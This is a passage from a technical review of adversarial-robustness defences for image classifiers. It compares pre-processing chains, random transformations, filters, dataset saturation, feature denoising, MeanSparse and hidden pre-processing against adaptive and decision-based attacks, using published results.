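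A stage can also undo the benefit of the one before it. In the 2018 study, adding the maximum filter after tanh lowered an adversarially trained MNIST network's accuracy under attack by about 11 points. Each stage may also lower clean accuracy, which robust accuracy cannot exceed.

### Following pixels through a chain

The effect of a chain depends on the order of its stages and the range of values each one receives. Rakin and colleagues rounded to 15 levels but did not state what range the levels covered. The table below assumes that pixels run from 0 to 1, that the levels (numbered 0 to 14) cover the same range, and that the quantiser clips values outside it to the nearest end. Normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation of clean digits whose pixels are 13% white stroke and 87% black background.

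| Stages, in order | Pixel 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Sigmoid, rounding | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Tanh, rounding | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Normalisation, rounding | 0 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Tanh, normalisation, rounding | 0 | 0 | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Normalisation, tanh, rounding | 0 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 14 |

Sigmoid maps the picture to only 4 of the 15 levels, while tanh uses 12. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise black to 0.3 and lower white to 0.7. The two shades are then four levels apart after tanh but only one level apart after sigmoid, where their thermometer codes differ by a single digit. This may be one reason sigmoid did so much worse than tanh in the 2018 study.

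Sigmoid's small number of levels is probably not the whole reason. The contrast that remains, relative to the clean picture, is similar for both functions, at one level out of three for sigmoid and four out of eleven for tanh. Having few levels isn't necessarily harmful on MNIST, since rounding to two worked well there. In that case there was a single boundary, and the attacker could not push black or white pixels across it. With sigmoid, the outer boundaries fall at original pixel values of about 0.14 and 0.75, and the attacker can push pixels across both.

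Normalising before rounding pushes most values outside the quantiser's range. The background becomes −0.39 and the stroke 2.59, so clipping sends them to levels 0 and 14. Clipping then acts approximately like a threshold, turning pixels below about 0.14 black and those above about 0.45 white, while the other levels share the narrow band between them. This removes a change from 0 to 0.1 or from 1 to 0.7. But it enlarges a change from 0 to 0.3, which now moves the pixel by 7 levels instead of 4, or by 11 if tanh comes first.

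If the attacker alters the whole batch, the threshold moves too. For example, if every background rises to 0.3 and every stroke falls to 0.7, the band runs from about 0.35 to 0.49, so the background returns to level 0 and the stroke to level 14. This shift could have contributed to the high MNIST figures, if the quantiser did cover 0 to 1.

The same range would damage photographs. If a batch has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, every pixel darker than 0.5 becomes black and every pixel brighter than 0.75 becomes white. This loss of detail might explain part of the drop in clean accuracy on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Rounding first would avoid the loss, because normalisation would then only rescale the 15 levels.

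### Weak defences against an adaptive attacker

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. One defence they attacked was the feature-squeezing detector, which in their tests compared the classifier's outputs for the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy.

They adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack to each part:

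- **Colour depth.** Rounding gives no gradient, so they ran the attack without it, rounded the picture after every step and checked whether the classifier got it wrong. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the closest success.
- **Smoothing.** They included the median filter in the network under attack.
- **Full detector.** They followed the gradients for the original and smoothed copies together and kept only pictures that all three comparisons let through.

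The attack succeeded on every picture in every test below. The table gives the average size of the change to a picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colours (1 bit for MNIST, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter, 2 by 2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Detector with both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

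On MNIST, getting past the detector required a change 23% larger than defeating its strongest part alone, but on CIFAR-10 it required a smaller change than defeating the strongest part. The CIFAR-10 result is odd, because a picture that gets past the detector should usually also fool the classifier after its colour depth is reduced. The attack on colour depth reduction alone probably missed adversarial examples closer to the original pictures, so the figure of 0.945 overstates the strength of that part.

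For comparison, changing every pixel by the usual budget would give a total change of 8.4 on MNIST and 1.7 on CIFAR-10. The changes in the table are smaller overall, although some individual pixels may have exceeded the budget. A larger median filter could help the attacker. On MNIST, a 5 by 5 window reduced the necessary change to 0.612.

He and colleagues also combined three detectors that were not designed to work together. The first examines the image, the second examines the network's inner layers, and the third estimates how unusual the values in the last hidden layer are. The combined system rejects a CIFAR-10 image if any of the three detectors flags it. The average change needed to fool it was 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the undefended network.

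The next table shows how often adversarial examples made against one detector also fooled the others, which helps to explain why combining the detectors achieved so little.

| Made against | Fools picture detector | Fools inner-layer detector | Fools last-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Last-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

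The last-layer detector adds almost nothing to either of the others, because most perturbations that fool the others also fool it. Fewer perturbations fool both the picture and inner-layer detectors, but the attacker could still find some that fooled all three.

### Random combinations of many transformations

An attacker can prepare for a fixed, known sequence of stages. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) drew a new sequence for every prediction from a large set of individually weak transformations. They reasoned that no single perturbation could remain effective against so many different combinations. They reported accuracy under attack on ImageNet up to 24 times that of earlier work, even after allowing for obfuscated gradients.

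The defence, known as BaRT, included transformations without useful gradients, so Raff and colleagues had attacked it with BPDA, using small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations as stand-ins. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT and tested these stand-ins on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, with ε = 16/255 and 40 attack steps.

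| Gradients used by the attacker | Accuracy, 26 transformations | Accuracy, 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Trained stand-ins | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity function | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where available, stand-ins elsewhere | 25.24% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.06% |

The trained approximations of the transformations did worse than ignoring the transformations. They could move information by fewer than 11 pixels, so they could not reproduce the cropping of an image 224 pixels wide. Errors also built up across the sequence, since one bad approximation can spoil the gradient for all of it. Adding stages can therefore weaken a poorly designed attack without making the system more robust.

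Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest version of the defence they could, using only differentiable transformations and an automated search for the best settings. They also built a stronger attack. It averages the class scores over several random draws before computing the loss, whereas ordinary EOT averages the losses. It gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcuts and uses momentum to steady its steps.

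| Attack on the tuned defence | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Imagenette, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| PGD with EOT | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| New attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

On Imagenette, ordinary EOT had missed adversarial examples for most of the pictures. AutoAttack was weaker still, partly because it usually stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. When the defence is random, that mistake may be due to chance, and the classifier may get the same input right on the next random draw.

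Some robustness remained on CIFAR-10, but ordinary adversarial training reached a higher accuracy, 45.30%. Adding adversarial training to the random defence raised its accuracy to 41.30% on CIFAR-10 but to only 8.68% on Imagenette. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the 50 attack steps they used in training were too few, since even their best attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off.

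### Noise followed by a filter

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reports that two simple stages can achieve more together than the sum of their separate gains. The first stage adds random noise to each pixel, and the second smooths the picture repeatedly with a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels but gives less weight to those whose values differ from the centre pixel. In the first smoothing pass, a neighbour that differs by 0.1 gets about 61% of the weight of an identical one at the same distance, and a neighbour that differs by 0.6 gets almost none, so edges stay sharp.

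Their theory concerns the shape of the region of altered pictures that the classifier gets wrong. An ideal filter pulls an altered picture back towards the original, so it fails if even a thin thread of that region reaches close to the original. Noise moves the picture in a random direction, which usually takes it out of a thin thread but not out of a thick ball. To defeat both the filter and the noise, the region must be thick and close to the original, which may not be possible if its volume is fixed.

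For noise alone, they give this upper limit on the attack's chance of success:

1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ)

Here ρ is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the region, σ is the overall size of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula isn't a reliable limit in high dimensions. With ρ = 2σ it gives 95%, but in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions the length of the noise is almost always close to σ, so practically every noisy picture would stay inside the ball. The theory also assumes a filter that leaves clean pictures unchanged, so it gives a reason to try the combination but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

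The first experiment used ordinary training on CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.03. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, ran for ten steps. The EOT attack ran for 50 steps, with two random draws at each step.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | APGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-processing | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
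| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 30.8% | 28.1% | 15.1% |

Under EOT, the combination gained 18.7 points, compared with 12.8 for the sum of the two separate gains. It also gained more than the sum under three of the other four attacks, and it lowered clean accuracy by less than the two separate reductions added together.

These figures should be read with caution. Single-step FGSM was more effective than ten-step APGD against every network with noise except the one that filtered first. This is a warning sign of gradient masking. Two random draws per step is also a small number; Gu and colleagues used eight, and Popovic and colleagues used 25. Adding up the accuracy gains from each stage can also be misleading. If a filter doubles the smallest perturbation that fools a network from 0.01 to 0.02, accuracy at ε = 0.03 doesn't change, but the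 same filter may raise that threshold above 0.03 in a network with noise.

The extra gain disappeared on Imagenet10, another set of ten ImageNet classes, at ε = 0.015. Under EOT, accuracy was 11.5% without pre-processing, 28.1% with the filter, 36.1% with noise and 37.1% with noise followed by the filter. The last two differ by less than the variation between runs. Stalder and colleagues suggest that the gains had reached a limit, although clean accuracy was still almost 50 points higher than accuracy under attack.

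They also combined pre-processing with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. For a network trained for 2,400 epochs (passes through the training data), pre-processing raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 64.40% to 73.08%, or to 70.9% when the attack included EOT. Their largest network reached 74.32%, slightly above the previous best of 73.71%, but fell to 73.00% with EOT. Because AutoAttack with EOT did so badly against random transformations, even the lower figures may be too high.

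The attackers in these tests knew about the pre-processing, and one attack, TABPDA, was designed for it. TABPDA omits the noise and follows the gradient through the filter alone, because the noise averages to zero. Omitting the noise would be exact for a mean filter, but a bilateral filter's weights depend on the noise, so its average output for noisy pictures generally differs from its output for the noise-free picture.

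Pre-processing still added at least 5.5 points under every attack in this comparison, including TABPDA. Stalder and colleagues take this as evidence of real robustness, but they ran TABPDA for only ten steps, and on Imagenet10 it was weaker than the EOT attack against every network, even the one without pre-processing. They acknowledge that gradient masking by the filter may explain some of the larger gains.

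### When a combination can beat its strongest part

A combination can work better than its strongest stage alone if one stage limits the attacker to perturbations that another stage removes. Feature squeezing follows this idea by combining colour-depth reduction, which removes small changes to many pixels, with a median filter, which removes large changes to a few.

On digits, rounding to black or white leaves the attacker mainly the grey pixels along the edges of the strokes. The median filter's output is easy to change there, because a 3 by 3 window may contain five black pixels and four white ones, and flipping one of the black pixels changes the median.

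The benefit must also outweigh any loss of clean accuracy, and each stage must pass on values in a range that the next can use. Even then, higher accuracy under attack may only mean that the longer chain is harder to attack. Experimenters can reduce this risk by also testing the combined system on every perturbation they found against the separate parts.

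## Which stages still help when the classifier is adversarially trained?

To find out whether a stage adds anything to adversarial training, experimenters need to compare two adversarially trained networks that differ only in that stage. They must attack each network as a whole system, including any pre-processing, with usable gradients and the same perturbation budget on the original pixels.

Fixed input stages have done badly in similar tests. Under BPDA, thermometer encoding with adversarial training did worse on CIFAR-10 than adversarial training alone, and rounding to 16 levels gained less than two points. The 2018 study measured tanh's three-point gain only against the LS-PGA attack. Athalye and colleagues also found that PixelDefend, which uses a model of natural images to replace each input with a more likely image close to it, added no robustness when placed in front of an adversarially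 trained classifier.

### Altering the dataset

One experiment seems to contradict these results. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019), Ding, Lui and colleagues altered whole datasets, then trained and attacked networks on the altered images. They noticed that MNIST pixels are mostly black or white and that adversarial training works far better there than on CIFAR-10. To make CIFAR-10 more like MNIST, they pushed each pixel value x towards 0 or 1:

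s(x) = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

A saturation level of p = 2 leaves the image unchanged, lower levels pull pixels towards mid-grey, and an infinite level rounds every value to 0 or 1. The attack was ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255.

| Saturation level | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
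| 2 (original images) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

From the original images to level 16, accuracy under attack rises by 36 points, while the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy falls by 5.5 points. The paper's text gives slightly different accuracies for level 16 (79.7% under attack and 80.0% clean), but its detailed results list those figures at higher levels.

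Smoothing had the opposite effect on MNIST. Ding and colleagues averaged each pixel with its neighbours and kept the larger of the average and the original value, which puts a grey border around each stroke. With ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of PGD, the adversarially trained networks scored as follows.

| MNIST version | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded to black and white | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Original | 99.2% | 95.1% |
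| Smoothed, 2 by 2 window | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| Smoothed, 5 by 5 window | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| Smoothed, 8 by 8 window | 97.9% | 83.1% |

Gradient masking can't explain the whole pattern, because Ding and colleagues also used a training method that gives a proven upper limit on the error under any permitted perturbation. That limit was 3.00% on the black-and-white digits, where clean accuracy was 97.65%, and 37.70% on the original digits.

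### Why this does not make saturation a defence

In these experiments, the attacker changed the pixels after saturation. When saturation is used as a pre-processing stage, the attacker changes the pixels before it, and saturation may then enlarge the change. Ding and colleagues distinguish their method from pre-processing because they treat the transformed images as a new dataset.

At level 16, the formula takes the eighth root of |2x − 1|. If the attacker raises a mid-grey pixel by 8/255, from 0.5 to 0.531, |2x − 1| rises from 0 to 0.063. The eighth root of 0.063 is 0.71, and the formula halves this, so the classifier receives a change of about 0.35, eleven times the attacker's.

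| Original pixel | After saturation | Raised by 8/255, then saturated | Change the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.854 | 0.354 |
| 0.6 | 0.909 | 0.923 | 0.014 |

The stage shrinks most changes and greatly enlarges those near mid-grey. As with rounding, the two effects roughly cancel if pixel values are evenly spread, so the average change is still about ε. In the experiments on saturated data, no pixel reaching the classifier could change by more than 0.031.

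Infinite saturation is the same as rounding to two levels. When Chen and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network through this rounding, it kept 34.30% accuracy, compared with 79.7% in the saturation experiment. They had not retrained the network on rounded images, so where the attacker acts may explain only part of the gap. On MNIST, where few pixels lie near the threshold, accuracy was similar in the two experiments, at 97.32% with rounding and 98.1% with saturation.

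An example from the same paper illustrates how much an alteration can matter when the attacker acts after it. Suppose an image has d pixels with independent, evenly spread values, and its class depends only on whether the first pixel exceeds 0.5. An attacker can change the class only if that pixel is within ε of 0.5, which happens for 2ε of the images, or 6.3% at ε = 8/255. A reversible rearrangement of the images can make the class depend instead on whether all the pixels add up to more than d/2. A perfect classifier still exists, but the attacker can now fool it on at least this share of the images:

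1 − 1/(4dε²)

With CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, the share is 92%. If the attacker had to act before the rearrangement, the share would still be 6.3%, because the defender could reverse the rearrangement.

### What makes some data easier to defend?

Ding and colleagues tested several explanations for the effect of the data, without finding one that covers all of it.

The first possible explanation was that saturation leaves the attacker fewer permitted perturbations, because a black pixel can only become brighter and a white one can only become darker. Fully saturating CIFAR-10 images shrinks the volume of the permitted region by a factor of about 2²⁹⁸⁸. But when PGD could push pixels below 0 or above 1, accuracy under attack on the saturated images fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%. On black-and-white MNIST it fell from 98.1% to 96.1%.

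Saturation also moves images of different classes further apart, and greater distance went with higher accuracy under attack. To separate distance from other effects, the researchers reduced the contrast of the original and black-and-white digits until their classes were as close together as those of the smoothed digits. Distance can't be the full explanation, because accuracy under attack still varied at the same distance, from 91.3% on digits smoothed with a 3 by 3 window to 94.6% on the low-contrast originals and 98.6% on the low-contrast black-and-white digits.

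Larger networks did not make up the difference either. On the original CIFAR-10, making the network four times as wide raised its accuracy under attack from 50.4% to 90.3% on training images, but lowered it from 45.5% to 43.2% on test images. More training images did help on CIFAR-10, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off at the full dataset.

The choice of dataset can thus change how robust adversarial training appears. On Fashion-MNIST, replacing each picture with an outline of its edges lowered an ordinary network's clean accuracy from 92.7% to 88.3%, but raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 65.3% to 86.6%. Here too, the attacker changed the outlines, not the original pictures.

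### Filters inside the network

Smoothing has done better inside adversarially trained networks. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, observed that a small perturbation of an image produces what looks like strong noise in a network's feature maps. They added four denoising blocks to a 152-layer ResNet for ImageNet. Each block works as follows:

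1. A filter smooths the feature maps.
2. A learned layer mixes the smoothed maps at each position.
3. The block adds the result to the original, unsmoothed maps.

The network can therefore learn how much of the filter's output to use, and it keeps detail that the filter would have removed. The best filter was non-local means, which replaces each value with an average over the entire map, weighted towards positions with similar features.

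Xie and colleagues trained all the networks on 30-step PGD examples with a budget of 16/256, about twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The attacker could follow gradients through the filters and targeted a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without denoising | 62.32% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| With non-local denoising | 65.30% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

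The gain from denoising persists under a very long attack, which is better evidence than most input stages have. But clean accuracy also rose by three points, so much of the improvement may come from a better classifier. Of the pictures each network classified correctly when clean, the network without denoising still classified 63% correctly under the long attack, and the network with denoising 65%. An attacker who accepted any wrong class would probably lower both networks' accuracy further.

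The other filters were 3 by 3 mean, median and bilateral filters. Under white-box attack, all of them gave higher accuracy than the plain network, a network with ordinary extra layers and a network whose added blocks had no filter, so extra layers alone don't explain the gain. The filter helped only when a learned layer followed it. Without that layer, accuracy under the ten-step attack fell to 52.1%, slightly below that of the network without denoising.

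Against black-box attacks, the type of filter mattered more. Xie and colleagues used the five best attacks from a 2017 competition, doubled the budget to 32/256, and counted a picture as correct only if the network classified all five attacked versions correctly.

| Addition to the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Four blocks without a filter | 44.1% |
| Four blocks with a mean, median or bilateral filter | 43.6% to 44.4% |
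| Four blocks with a non-local filter | 46.2% or 46.4%, depending on the weights |
| A non-local filter after every residual block | 49.5% |

Local smoothing, the kind the 2018 study used on the input, was no better here than a block with no filter. Non-local smoothing was about two points better than the block with no filter.

### Blocking small changes in the activations

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, added a fixed operation to networks that had already finished adversarial training. They reasoned that values close to a feature's average say little about the picture's class, so an attacker can exploit small changes there while the classifier makes little use of them. For each channel of feature values, they calculated the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over the training images. Just before each activation function, they then replaced any value a that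 was close to the mean:

a becomes μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and otherwise stays the same.

If a channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and α is 0.25, every value between −0.25 and 0.25 becomes 0. A change from 0.10 to 0.20 disappears, but a change from 0.24 to 0.26 becomes a change from 0 to 0.26. Rounding also removes some changes and enlarges others, but this operation leaves values outside this range unaltered.

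Amini and colleagues applied this to the leading adversarially trained networks of the time, without changing their weights, and tested them with AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after | AutoAttack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.68% → 93.63% | 73.71% → 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% → 75.17% | 42.67% → 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% → 78.86% | 59.56% → 62.12% |

Without adversarial training, the operation was nearly useless. With α = 0.35, it raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 49.09% to 56.36% at a budget of only 1/255, but accuracy was 0.03% at 4/255.

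MeanSparse masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge, because its output is constant inside the blocked band and the gradient there is zero. They therefore tried two further attacks on a smaller, adversarially trained ResNet-18. These were the gradient-free Square Attack and a 50-step PGD attack with a penalty that discouraged changes to blocked values, so that the perturbation would rely on changes that get through. The last row of the table gives the stronger of the PGD attack's two versions in each case.

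| Attack on ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Without MeanSparse | α = 0.2 | α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.59% | 84.32% | 83.51% |
| Square Attack | 57.37% | 60.30% | 61.52% |
| Auto-PGD | 49.12% | 50.37% | 51.36% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 51.56% | 53.89% | 55.50% |
| PGD with the penalty | 51.56% | 53.56% | 55.26% |

The gain under Square Attack is encouraging, because zero gradients can't hinder that attack. But Square Attack fools fewer pictures than the gradient attacks, so it may miss many adversarial examples. The adapted attack adds little evidence of robustness because it is weaker than Auto-PGD, a standard attack that isn't tailored to MeanSparse. At α = 0.2, the adapted attack left accuracy three points higher than Auto-PGD did.

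The adapted attack, as described, still follows the true gradient, which is zero for the values MeanSparse blocks. A stronger test would use BPDA, replacing MeanSparse with the identity function on the backward pass. Because MeanSparse leaves the weights unchanged, an attacker could also compute perturbations on the original network and try them on the defended one. No outside group appears to have published either test, so MeanSparse's gain of 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 is plausible but unconfirmed.

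Outside tests can change such figures a great deal. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-tested another defence from the same year and found severe gradient masking. Using standard adaptive methods, they cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 8/255 from 62% to 11%. Attacks need checking too, since a bug in an earlier version of their evaluation made the perturbations ten times too large.

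*Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) makes a similar addition to existing robust networks, a function that sets some values to zero. Its checks for gradient masking include AutoAttack and certification by randomised smoothing. The certification results improved in most settings, which is useful evidence because a certificate doesn't depend on the attacker's gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of 4.99 points for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, measured over a set of attacks. This is larger than MeanSparse's gain, but the starting network was much weaker than those that lead the rankings.

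### The best reported accuracy on CIFAR-10

The public leaderboard RobustBench (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*) ranks adversarially trained networks mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the leaderboard's 98 robust networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. MeanSparse still has the highest accuracy under attack, at 75.28%. Stalder and colleagues' (2026) best result for noise followed by a filter is about one percentage point lower. The newest networks in Bunzel's analysis date from 2024, so higher accuracy may have been reported elsewhere.

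The leading CIFAR-10 networks that Amini and colleagues name are all large and adversarially trained, and none relies on a fixed stage in front of the classifier. MeanSparse acts on values inside the networks. The absence of input stages may partly reflect the rules of the RobustBench leaderboard, which restricts the kinds of model it accepts so that one standard set of attacks can estimate their robustness without an adaptive attack for each.

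Most of the progress since 2018 has come from better adversarial training. In late 2020, RobustBench listed Mądry and colleagues' network at 44.04% and the best network at 65.87%. The best network had trained on extra data, and a network of the same design scored 57.14% without it. That difference of almost nine points is more than five times what MeanSparse later added to the leading network. It also fits Ding and colleagues' finding that robustness on CIFAR-10 improves with more training images.

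Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy. The leading robust network classifies 93.6% of unchanged pictures correctly, 5.9 points below the best ordinary network. Those two networks also differ in design, so Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary networks of the same design. Across the 41 CIFAR-10 networks with an exact match, the robust versions averaged 7.9 points lower.

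## Does it help to hide the pre-processing from the attacker?

A white-box attacker knows the pre-processing stage and can use that knowledge in attacks such as BPDA. In the revised version of their 2018 study, Rakin and colleagues proposed hiding the stage to prevent such attacks, which they called blind pre-processing.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker still has most of what a white-box attacker would have:

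- the network's architecture
- its weights and gradients
- the training algorithm
- the training data, both before and after pre-processing

The attacker doesn't know what function the pre-processing stage computes, can't calculate gradients through it, and can't run pictures through it without a secret key.

Rakin and colleagues would build the pre-processing stage from logic gates that can each perform several functions, with the key selecting which one. The gates look the same whatever they do, so an attacker who opens the chip can't tell from the layout which function each gate performs. They had products such as self-driving cars in mind.

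They accepted the finding of Athalye and colleagues that defences relying on obfuscated gradients fail against an attacker who can approximate the pre-processing stage. But they thought such an attacker had unrealistic freedom, and argued that these defences will work again if nobody can approximate the stage.

The study doesn't test this argument, because no experiment compares an attacker who knows the stage with one who doesn't.

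Hiding the pre-processing also can't raise robust accuracy, because robust accuracy doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. It can only make adversarial examples harder to find, and an attacker can produce some of them without searching, such as the uniform grey picture at ε = 0.5.

### Counting keys

Rakin and colleagues support their proposal by counting keys. A stage with M inputs and N logic gates has 2^(M+3N) possible keys. With 256 inputs and one gate, there are 2²⁵⁹ keys, or about 9 × 10⁷⁷, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10⁶¹ years.

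The number of possible keys matters only if the attacker has to guess the key. Suppose the key selects one way to shuffle the 784 pixels of a small greyscale picture. The number of possible shuffles has 1,931 digits, but an attacker who has a few varied pictures, both before and after shuffling, can work out where each pixel moved by matching its shades across the pictures.

Tanh is even easier to work out because it acts on each pixel separately. An 8-bit pixel can have only 256 shades, so a table of 256 entries describes the stage completely. Rakin and colleagues allow the attacker to see the training data before and after pre-processing, which is how the attacker can fill in the table. MNIST's 55,000 training digits provide about 43 million pixel values for this. The table would also show which shades the quantiser rounds to the same level.

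Batch normalisation introduces two unknowns for each batch, the mean and the standard deviation. An attacker who can see the values before rounding can calculate both from two pixels of different shades.

Rakin and colleagues are inconsistent about what the attacker can obtain. They write that the attacker can access the pre-processing stage's inputs and outputs, but also that nobody without the key can generate such data. Keeping the key secret doesn't help if the attacker already has the training data from before and after pre-processing.

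Even without the processed data, an attacker wouldn't have to consider all 9 × 10⁷⁷ possible functions, because the study reports which stages work best and the attacker can test a guess by checking whether the network still classifies clean pictures correctly.

### Should a defence depend on a secret?

Cryptographers follow a rule, usually credited to Auguste Kerckhoffs (1883), that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Blind pre-processing has a key, but it doesn't meet the standard cryptographers set for a good cipher, which should protect its key even from an attacker who has many inputs and their outputs.

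Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, including the weights, but argue that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and submit queries. Rakin and colleagues reveal the weights but block queries to the pre-processing stage. They don't say whether the attacker may query the whole system. Such queries would be hard to prevent in a car that anyone can buy.

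However, owners of real systems do withhold details, and an imperfect secret can still be useful. Athalye and colleagues note that image quilting, a defence that rebuilds a picture from patches of clean pictures, may be stronger if the attacker doesn't fully know the process. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that many security measures depend on a small secret, such as a cryptographic key or the random placement of a program in memory. They think a defender should aim to make attacks harder until the classifier is no longer the weakest part of the system.

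### Attacks through a substitute network

An attacker who can't calculate gradients through a system can still make adversarial examples on a substitute network and use them against the system. Examples transferred from another network reduced the accuracy of a network with thermometer encoding to 67%.

The attacker in *Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) could submit pictures and see the score for every class, but did not know the weights, the training data or even that there was a defence. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with thermometer encoding, the attack succeeded on 96% to 99% of 100 pictures with one substitute model and on all of them with four.

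However, the perturbations were large. With four substitutes, their L2 norm averaged 2.79, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 8/255 allows at most 1.7. The result shows that an attacker can find adversarial examples without knowing the pre-processing stage, but it doesn't measure accuracy within that budget.

They also tested a defence that randomly sets half of an MNIST image's pixels to zero, this time with a fixed perturbation budget of ε = 0.25. Its designers had reported that it resisted 71.44% of adversarial examples. Against a rebuilt version, the substitute attack succeeded on 94 of 100 digits, where success meant that the network was wrong in more than half of 100 runs. Under the strictest criterion, the attack still succeeded on 75.

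Access to the class scores was important to these results. Hashemi and colleagues found that older attacks without this access often failed or needed perturbations so large that even a person would struggle to label the picture. A defender may therefore gain more by hiding the scores than the pre-processing.

### Attackers who see only the final answer

Some attacks use only the predicted class. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced one that starts from a large perturbation and shrinks it while keeping the image misclassified. The paper describes such attacks as more robust to simple defences than attacks that use gradients or scores.

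A simple pre-processing stage can hinder attackers considerably if they don't know about it. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, attacked an ImageNet classifier with and without ordinary pre-processing such as resizing or compression. In one example, adding pre-processing increased the average perturbation from 3.7 to 28.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Longer attacks and better settings did not solve the problem.

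The attacks do badly because many different pictures become identical after pre-processing. An attacker who doesn't know this wastes queries on changes that never reach the classifier and spreads the perturbation over pixels that pre-processing discards. The following figures are for HopSkipJump, one of the attacks tested, with any wrong class counted as a success.

| Stage | Average perturbation, stage unknown |
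|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels wide | 4.2 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels wide, keeping one pixel from each block | 16.5 |

Discarded pixels explain these increases almost exactly. If the attacker spreads similar changes over the whole picture, the total should grow in proportion to the picture's width. Cropping should increase the total by a factor of 256/224, or 1.14, and shrinking by 1,024/224, or 4.6. Multiplying 3.6 by these factors gives 4.1 and 16.5.

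When Sitawarin and colleagues adapted the attack to cropping, the average fell back to 3.6. If the limit were on each pixel's change, the attacker would still waste queries, but this kind of protection would be much weaker, because altering discarded pixels doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

Sitawarin and colleagues also showed that an attacker can often identify a common pre-processing stage with a few hundred queries. The attacker only has to do this once and can reuse the result for every later picture. When the stage was known, their attacks worked as well as they had on the classifier alone. A less common stage could take longer to identify, and the method assumes that the system accepts any picture the attacker submits.

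### Unknown pre-processing in face recognition

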